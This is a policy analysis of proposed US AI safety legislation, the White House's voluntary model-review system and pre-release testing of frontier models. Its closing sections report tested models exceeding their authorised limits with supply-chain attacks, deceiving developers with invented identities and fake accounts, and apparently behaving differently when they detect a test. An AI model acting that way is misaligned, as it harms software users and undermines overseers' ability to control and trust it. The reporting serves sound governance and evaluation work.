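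Audits can also cover dangers that arise inside a company. Broadband Breakfast traced the attack on Hugging Face, for example, to a test of an unreleased OpenAI model. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited the incident when she backed the Frontier Act, saying in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

There is also no agreed standard for how dangerous a model must be before officials should refuse it. A few years of published tests and audits might supply the evidence for one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a research group that promotes outside audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far but still wanted improvements.

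### How the Frontier Act would work

The bill keeps the core of the pair's June draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, but drops its sections on workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

A company's duties would depend on its size, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks, before or when it releases the model, and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it kept to that framework. A company that promised little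 in its framework could pass the audit more easily, although Commerce would set minimum requirements.

A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an evaluator licensed by Commerce. The evaluator would judge whether the company's protections were good enough and could see its unredacted records at any time. A smaller developer would have no such evaluator to warn of problems.

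Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, protections are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Heron would fail, because its expected damage is twice its expected benefits. The evaluator could prescribe corrective action, but failing this standard would not by itself let the commerce secretary stop the release.

For that, the secretary would need to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of these ways:

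- The model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" may be a weaker requirement than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk has to be present even if the harm is not. A model that explains how to make a nerve agent arguably creates a present risk as soon as outsiders can use it, before anyone has made the agent. A developer would argue that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and a court might agree.

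The secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation would be a crime.

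Commerce could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. As computing gets cheaper, raising it would exempt companies whose models are no longer unusual. But covering a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold would take another act of Congress.

### Other plans in the House

Trahan has since revised the bill. According to Lau and colleagues, the revision would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Such development happens inside the company, so a check at public release would come too late to control it. The July bill would stop states from adding duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting, while the revision would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the start of December.

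Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. Senator Warner has a separate bill with the same short name. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes required safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, with states free to go further. Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used, and that outsiders should check it.

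Jacobs described an emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the law used that phrase without setting a minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, officials could act against smaller dangers than the Frontier Act covers. But "immediate" might be harder to prove than "present or impending". The announcement does not say which official would decide. Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released a discussion draft of the full text on 2 December.

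The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give emergency powers to the Homeland Security Department. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). They would report covered incidents within 15 days, and the department could then order a shutdown. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not cover a repeat of that breach. Broadband Breakfast noted that a covered incident must occur outside structured testing and involve a system that the company offers to others.

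### The Senate draft and Anthropic's draft

Senate majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on companies, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of the talks in September. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not yet published any text and were still discussing how much power officials should have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

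A duty of care could be stricter than a list of required reports, because a company that published every required report might still break the law by ignoring a sensible precaution. If officials could block any model they judged unsafe, without showing imminent danger, the Senate plan would come close to an approval regime. The main difference would be that a company could go ahead unless officials objected.

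Anthropic has circulated its own draft among lawmakers, which Politico revealed in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would have to show that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell Commerce, the same limit as in the Frontier Act.

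### When each plan could stop Heron

Suppose the AI model Heron explains how to make a nerve agent, in detail that nobody can find elsewhere. Its developer, which is large enough to need a licensed evaluator under the Frontier Act, releases the model on 1 March. On 10 March the evaluator concludes that Heron poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The table assumes that each plan is already law and fully in operation.

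| Plan | What officials must show | Who decides | When it could stop Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act, July version | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, subject to court review | By 13 March, if the secretary acts as soon as the evaluator reports |
| Trahan's revision, through state law | Whatever a stricter state law requires | State officials or courts | Only if a state has such a law |
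| SAFE AI Act outline | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not named in the announcement | Once officials can show that danger |
| Senate draft | That the model is unsafe, by a standard still under negotiation | The government, subject to court challenge | Possibly before release |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a listed cause | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Apparently never, for a nerve agent |
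| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Homeland Security Department | Only after an incident, and once Heron has earned $500 million in the prior year |

Under the Frontier Act, a provisional order issued on 13 March could last until 27 April. A final order could then keep Heron off the market until 26 July, after which the secretary would need a new finding. Commerce could also act before 1 March if it learned of the danger during development.

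Anthropic's draft would apparently not cover Heron, because CNA's list of causes includes biological weapons but not chemical ones. If Heron helped someone make a virus instead, Commerce could go to court as soon as the evaluator reported. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but a dispute over technical evidence might take much longer. If the company had published Heron's weights on 1 March, no later order could recall them.

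### What Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for

Anthropic's draft follows a framework that the company published in June. The draft would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would require them to test models, publish safety plans and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Its draft would override some state laws, which is consistent with that position only if the draft would be a strong federal law.

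Many safety advocates thought Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that it was much weaker than the Frontier Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. According to CNA, the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, and the draft would make such a suspension harder. It would bar every agency except Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce would have to persuade a judge.

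Anthropic has some reason to prefer a judge. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and a company in a dispute with the government may fear that officials will use safety as a pretext. The Frontier Act also restricts other agencies, but only when they act on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so they seem to keep their powers to act on other grounds. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though he too considered it weaker than the Frontier Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite the proposal.

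On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that went considerably further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it deemed unsafe. Evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access", and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one.

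Amodei still rejected a pause or ban, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Representative Casar replied that slowing development was not enough and repeated his call for a ban. But Amodei's outline is much closer to requiring government approval than the October draft is, at least if Commerce would not have to prove an imminent danger in court to show that a model is "unsafe".

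OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework includes evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably allow only companies that meet the requirements to sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that these measures rely on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

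The Frontier Act has the same problem. Each organisation that wants to evaluate developers would have to propose its own benchmarks and methods, and Commerce would decide whether they were adequate, so evaluators might disagree about the same model. But immature methods would do more damage under an approval regime, because a bad test could keep a safe model off the market.

### Are the thresholds too high?

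Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the company's plan lax and stressed the number of deaths. But Anthropic did not invent that number. The Frontier Act uses the same figures, 50 people and $1 billion, and Baker Botts noted that the company's draft borrows language from California's AI laws. Anthropic's plan and the Frontier Act differ more importantly in the dangers they list and in whether they require a judge.

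Baker Botts also observed that no disclosed incident had yet caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. Officials could act on a risk before anybody was hurt, so this does not prove the threshold is too high. Both plans cover cyberattacks like the one the models carried out on Hugging Face, but to halt the models, officials would also have had to show that a single incident could do damage on the required scale. The Frontier Act would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control regardless of the damage.

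The threshold leaves a serious gap for repeated harm. Suppose a model carries out 20 cyberattacks, each of which does $100 million in damage and could not have done much more. The total is $2 billion, but no single attack reaches the Frontier Act's threshold. Supporters of a high threshold can reply that prosecutors and civil courts already deal with smaller harms, and that shutting down a model used by hospitals and businesses can hurt people too. These are fair reasons to require serious danger, but they do not justify counting each attack separately.

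Truthout also objected that AI companies could pay their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft would forbid tying payment to the result, but an evaluator that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The Frontier Act would let Commerce revoke an evaluator's licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate protections. Congress could go further by having Commerce assign evaluators and charge the companies a fee.

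### The cost of waiting for proof

Advocates of approval object that an emergency power works only once somebody has found a danger and can prove it. The Frontier Act lets a company publish its risk report on the day it releases a model, so officials may learn of a danger only when the public does. If the tests are inconclusive, the secretary may have too little evidence for an order, and the company can keep selling the model. A strict approval law would make the developer do more tests before selling it.

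Defenders of the middle position can answer that officials need not wait for the release. A very large developer's evaluator would have access throughout the year, and an order could stop development or internal use. If the evaluator found Heron's nerve agent instructions in February, Commerce could act before the public had the model. An approval body would rely on similar tests, and if those tests failed to detect the danger, it would approve Heron and still need an emergency power afterwards.

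This answer is persuasive for dangers that testers can recognise early. It is much weaker when the evidence is unclear on release day and nobody can undo the release, as when a company publishes its weights. Requiring companies to file their risk reports 30 days before release would partly address this weakness, because Commerce would have time to read them and seek more evidence. Companies would still not need permission. Amodei's suggested wait of 60 to 90 days would not help here, because it concerns when a company may use a new model to build its successor, and the public could already have the model by then.

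## The case against approval, and the voluntary system

People oppose government approval of AI models for different reasons, and they don't all want the same alternative. Officials who fear losing to China may still want to see a powerful model before anyone else does. Civil libertarians may dislike that private access more than delay. Since June 2026 the United States has had a voluntary review system, which the White House designed to avoid licensing. Some opponents of licensing now think the voluntary system is worse than licensing would be.

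### The fear of losing to China

In May 2026, President Trump put off signing an order on AI reviews. He explained to reporters that he would not risk America's lead over China, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. House Speaker Mike Johnson has made the same argument against rushed regulation.

An American approval law would hold back American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The country with the better model can also use it for defence, for example to repair flaws in its power grid before a rival uses its own model to find them, and a review that delays the model would hold up those repairs.

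This objection is about delay, so it applies equally to a slow voluntary review and would mostly not apply to an approval body that answered within a week. Frazier and Rozenshtein, legal scholars who supported the order, concede that a company taking part in a 90-day review would release its model later than one that stayed out. How much the delay matters depends on the size of America's lead and on what else slows a release.

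### Making everyone ask first

An approval law makes everybody wait, including the accountants and translators who would never misuse a model, while a law against misuse punishes only the people who do. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious. If they clear a model that causes a disaster, everyone will know it was their mistake, but if they hold a model back, nobody can name the patients it would have helped.

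In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) predicted that a vetting agency would fall under the influence of the companies it regulated and punish firms that politicians disliked. He accused the FDA of imposing extra reviews on drugs for political reasons.

The Center for Data Innovation worries that required approval could make developers less cooperative. Its *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argued that CAISI, at its best, works with developers as a technical partner, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on compliance duties and penalties. A company might well show a partner a flaw that it would hide from an official who could block the product.

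That is a good reason to protect companies that report problems. But a partner with no legal power sees only what the company chooses to show. And punishing misuse afterwards works fairly well for fraud but does little good if the misuse has caused an epidemic.

### Models that anyone can copy

Open-source developers object that an approval law would try to license something anyone can copy. A licence works by controlling a supplier, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, no single supplier is left to control. Suppose officials approve an open-weight model because it refuses to help with nerve agents. A user can download it and retrain it until it stops refusing. If the law requires approval for every altered copy, officials will have to police thousands of people working at home. Otherwise, the public will learn little from the original approval about the versions in circulation.

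An American licensing requirement would not bind foreign developers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, noted that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are also building frontier models. Both have published model weights, so refusing to license an American open-weight model might just send its users to a Chinese one.

These objections are strong against a law that promises to control every copy, but weaker against a check on the first publication, because no one can stop the model after that. A hobbyist who adapts a published model would also use far less computing than the 10^26 operations in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The foreign models are a more serious problem, because blocking an American model achieves little if people can download an equally capable one from China.

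### Control over what a model may say

People use AI models to write, argue and look things up, so an official who decides which models companies may release has some influence over what people read and say. Courts might strike down an approval law on free-speech grounds, but officials could do considerable damage before a court ruled.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cited China's algorithm registry as a warning. The registry began as a light requirement that applied after release. Regulators then started withholding approval until a model's safety and ideology satisfied them, which turned the registry into a licensing system.

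An American administration could get a similar result without a written rule about content. A company earns nothing from a model until officials approve it, so the company might soften the model's answers about the president to get a quicker decision.

Congress could reduce the danger by allowing officials to refuse a model only if it helped with weapons or cyberattacks, and by giving companies a quick appeal. Some danger would remain, because an official can nearly always find a technical reason to ask another question. But officials can do the same in informal reviews, which leave no written decision for a company to challenge.

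### Regulating uses instead of models

Some researchers think approval regulates the wrong thing. Dean Ball, who later advised the White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) described a central dispute in AI policy over whether to regulate models or their uses. Those who prefer to regulate uses want developers to be free to experiment without needing licences or having to meet numerous technical standards.

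The argument rests on how little testing a model can reveal about the harm it will do. A hospital's security engineer and a thief may both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's records system and get the same answer, but the engineer will use it to repair the system and the thief to hold it to ransom. A test before release can show that the model finds flaws, but not who will ask it to or whether the hospital will have fixed them by then.

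The best-known advocates of this view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), people who share their view would strengthen existing rules and agencies to deal with particular applications, and would avoid drastic interventions. Before ChatGPT appeared, regulators had already applied each sector's rules to predictive software in hiring, credit, housing and public benefits.

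In May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos revived talk of licensing, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay on the drawbacks of extraordinary government intervention. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) quotes them as writing that "getting our policy act together is hard, but important". They were also thinking of future technologies and the health of the democratic process. If a government resorts to emergency measures whenever a new model causes alarm, it may never build the ordinary capacity to patch hospital software or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

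Their approach suits hiring and credit very well, because the employer or bank is easy to identify, its conduct causes the harm, and a court can order it to pay. It is much less suited to bioweapons, because a rule on the use of AI will not deter someone willing to start an epidemic. Better defences would help, but they take years to build, and a new model can arrive in months.

The attack on Hugging Face poses another problem for the theory because it happened during OpenAI's own testing, when no customer was misusing the models. One could call the test itself a "use" and hold OpenAI responsible, but that would mean regulating how a developer handles its models, which is different from regulating hospitals and banks.

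Ball ended up in between. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* reported that he wants the government to certify independent auditors, who would check each laboratory against its own published safety framework. No official would rule on individual models. His plan resembles the annual audits in the Frontier Act but lacks that bill's emergency powers.

### Why Trump withdrew the first order

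The White House had planned to set up its voluntary system on 21 May 2026, days after Bannon and his allies asked Trump for mandatory testing. It invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony but cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that he reportedly passed on the industry's fear that a voluntary review could turn into licensing and give China the lead. Another source offered a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation".

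The draft already included a clause, meant to answer Sacks's objection, stating that the order did not authorise any compulsory licensing. Trump kept that clause in the order he signed twelve days later. The main changes were to other provisions. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's comparison of the two versions, found that the draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model. Some in the industry wanted 14, and Trump settled on 30. He also added the commerce secretary to the list of officials the system's designers had to consult.

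The longer period would have been hard to manage. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so CAISI might have had six reviews open at once.

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought opponents of regulation had made a mistake in stopping the draft. Without it, the government would still get access to models, but through private deals with no stable rules. If a model then caused a serious cyberattack, a panicked White House would probably impose something much harsher than a voluntary review.

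### What the order of 2 June provides

Most of the order concerns the security of government computer networks. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where companies can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches. Section 3 deals with new models.

It tells officials to develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The director of the NSA then decides whether a model is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify.

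Secrecy has some value because it keeps developers from training their models to do well on the test, but it also leaves them unable to check the result. The law firm Wilson Sonsini observed that companies can do little to challenge a designation when the record is classified and the order defines no standard. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

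Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. These partners might be banks or utilities that need time to repair their systems.

Accounts differ on when the 30 days run. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described companies sharing models before public release. The narrower text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows the government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Morrison Foerster reads it the same way in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). So does Skadden in *New AI Executive Order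 Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), and it expects a limited release to partners after the government's access.

The difference affects timing. If the developer of a hypothetical model, Heron, plans to give it to a group of banks on 1 July, the government can have it from 1 June. The order doesn't limit how long the banks can have Heron before the public does, so public release might not come until the autumn. The order also leaves unclear what happens if the developer wants to release Heron to everyone at once.

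The clause that disclaims licensing covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of models, which would include open weights. But it only prevents anyone from reading Section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 5 leaves agencies with all the powers that other laws give them, so the Commerce Department can still use export controls against a model. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt forced into a review could not sue based on the disclaimer.

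Another part of the order follows the theory of regulating uses. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing criminal laws.

Officials finished the framework's details by the beginning of August and kept them confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, CBS News reported on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

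### What the September accord adds

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including in biosecurity and chemical threats, and that stop it from hacking other systems
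- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems

The accord covers more dangers than the June order, and it applies during training as well as after release. It could therefore cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. But it gives the government no new access to models. The auditors report to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires a company to hold back a model that does badly. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that it names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits that measured different things.

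Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the promises into law later. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

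The companies had little to do at first. On 3 December they agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, three months after signing. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported that they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

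Trump has put four officials in charge of a Super Intelligence Force, which held its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days, or until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. One of the four, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other failures to the government. The officials nevertheless warned the companies that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

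### Who takes part, and what a refusal costs

Most of the largest developers appear to cooperate. CAISI had agreements with leading laboratories before Trump signed the order. Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models, and the White House was publicly pressing Meta to do the same. Sam Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its newest model, and called the process "productive". Because companies can keep their participation secret, nobody outside the government can compile a full list of participants or tell whether a review has ever led a company to change a model.

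The order itself sets no penalty for staying out. A company that stays out gives up its say in choosing trusted partners and any early warning that the NSA considers its model dangerous. A small developer with no government business may find that acceptable. Steidler, in *Beware of Today's Executive Order on AI Vanishing Without Legislation*, expects some developers to skirt the framework for this reason unless Congress makes it law.

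Large companies have more to fear. Londoño called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and argued that a company that refused a review would probably face retaliation. He cited the export controls that forced Anthropic to take its Fable and Mythos models offline in June, and OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request.

Neither case quite proves his point. By its own account, Anthropic had worked with officials to test its model and had received assurances that it was safe, so the government was not punishing a refusal. OpenAI complied with a request, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Meta comes closest to a real test, because it was still outside the system in late June, and Hale reported that it faced public pressure as a result.

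The Anthropic case shows that officials can stop a model that has been through the voluntary process, using a power not mentioned in that process. A company's lawyers would take that seriously the next time the White House made a request. A developer of Anthropic's size therefore probably can't safely decline to take part, even though the system is legally voluntary. Ball similarly complained in June that testing had become an involuntary approval regime in which nobody knew what a laboratory had to do to get a model cleared.

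Londoño had been more hopeful at first. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, he called the June order "a step in the right direction". By July he thought that an FDA for AI, which he opposes, would at least have to give technical reasons for its decisions and allow companies to appeal. He now wants Congress to write a law that applies only to significant risks and limits what officials can do. Other opponents of approval may hesitate to support such a law, because a later Congress could turn it into an approval regime with a short amendment.

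## Whether testing before release would catch a dangerous model

Mandatory testing and approval both depend on testers recognising a dangerous model before the public can use it. Supporters can point to tests that have already found alarming abilities. Opponents reply that the tests are too unreliable to justify holding back a product. In the summer of 2026, AI models that companies were still testing broke into other organisations' systems, which added a doubt about whether testing before release happens early enough.

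### How testers measure a dangerous ability

Testers pick a kind of harm, such as a break-in to a company's network, and turn it into tasks they can score. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has 95 short hacking tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to combine many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company.

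The testers then try to get the model's best performance. They give it tools and plenty of time, and they switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, because an attacker may find a way round them. They also repeat the test, since a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts.

Those two successes prove that GPT-5.5 could do it under AISI's conditions. It is much harder to prove that a model can't do something. If a model succeeds a fifth of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is:

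(1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.11

So testers who made ten attempts would see no success about one time in nine, and might conclude that the model lacked the ability. If an attack works only once in 100 tries, testers who make 12 attempts will miss it 89 per cent of the time. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

More attempts will not help if the test limits what the model can do. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing changes which tasks it can solve, and even how fast the field seems to be advancing. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months three months earlier. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that the February estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million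 tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. By May, newer models had beaten that trend too.

No test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so an approval law can't sensibly demand such proof. The law would instead have to specify how many failed attempts to elicit the ability are enough, with what tools and at what expense.

### The network that was supposed to hold

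AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in. AISI told the models to take control of the research systems and left them to work out how.

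On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) is the source for the times and costs below, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* is the source for the number of runs.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
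|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. The limit of 2.5 million tokens that AISI had assumed in February would have stopped the run about 3 per cent of the way through, and the testers would have recorded a failure.

The range was easier to attack than a real network. Nobody was defending it, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.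 But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human helper might have produced even stronger results.

Despite these faults, AISI learned a lot in a short time. In April, after testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks. It wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos could break into well-defended ones (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). Eight months later, it had a harder range and a much clearer answer about two newer models.

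That answer came almost three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in tests against real software and hardware and exploited several previously unknown flaws. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top tier. OpenAI still concluded from its own investigation that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. An official who saw only Irregular's top-tier score could have thought Astra less dangerous than OpenAI did.

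AISI tested Astra with its safeguards switched off, but OpenAI sells the model with them on, so a finding that the model is dangerous does not settle whether the public should have it. Officials would need to test the safeguards too, and those tests could also miss attacks discovered later. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for producing jailbreaks that work against the best-defended systems. Safeguards that had survived every known attack in January might have failed a month later, even if the model had not changed.

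### What a model will do without being asked

Some models attack targets they were not told to attack. To test for this, AISI put GPT-6 Astra in a simulated hacking exercise before OpenAI released it. The instructions limited which systems it could attack, but the simulation also contained imitation internet sites outside those limits. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

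Astra also invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI made the limits in the instructions clearer, the attacks became occasional but did not stop.

OpenAI's own tests, also run before the release, suggested the opposite. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised limits. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

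Both results can be right because the tests were different. OpenAI gave the models ordinary programming work, whereas AISI gave them a hacking problem, turned off the filters that block attacks and left tempting targets nearby. Astra may be safer than Sol when doing ordinary programming and more dangerous in a hacking exercise. But a regulator would have to decide which test counts, and a company would prefer the one its model passes. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to its system card that observing no failures does not establish that Astra will behave reliably in other settings.

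Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, which weakens the evidence. A model may behave well because it has detected the test, or behave badly in a simulation because it has detected that nobody could get hurt. AISI named this as the main limitation of its September results. It still thought, after reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, that Astra might try the same thing outside a simulation.

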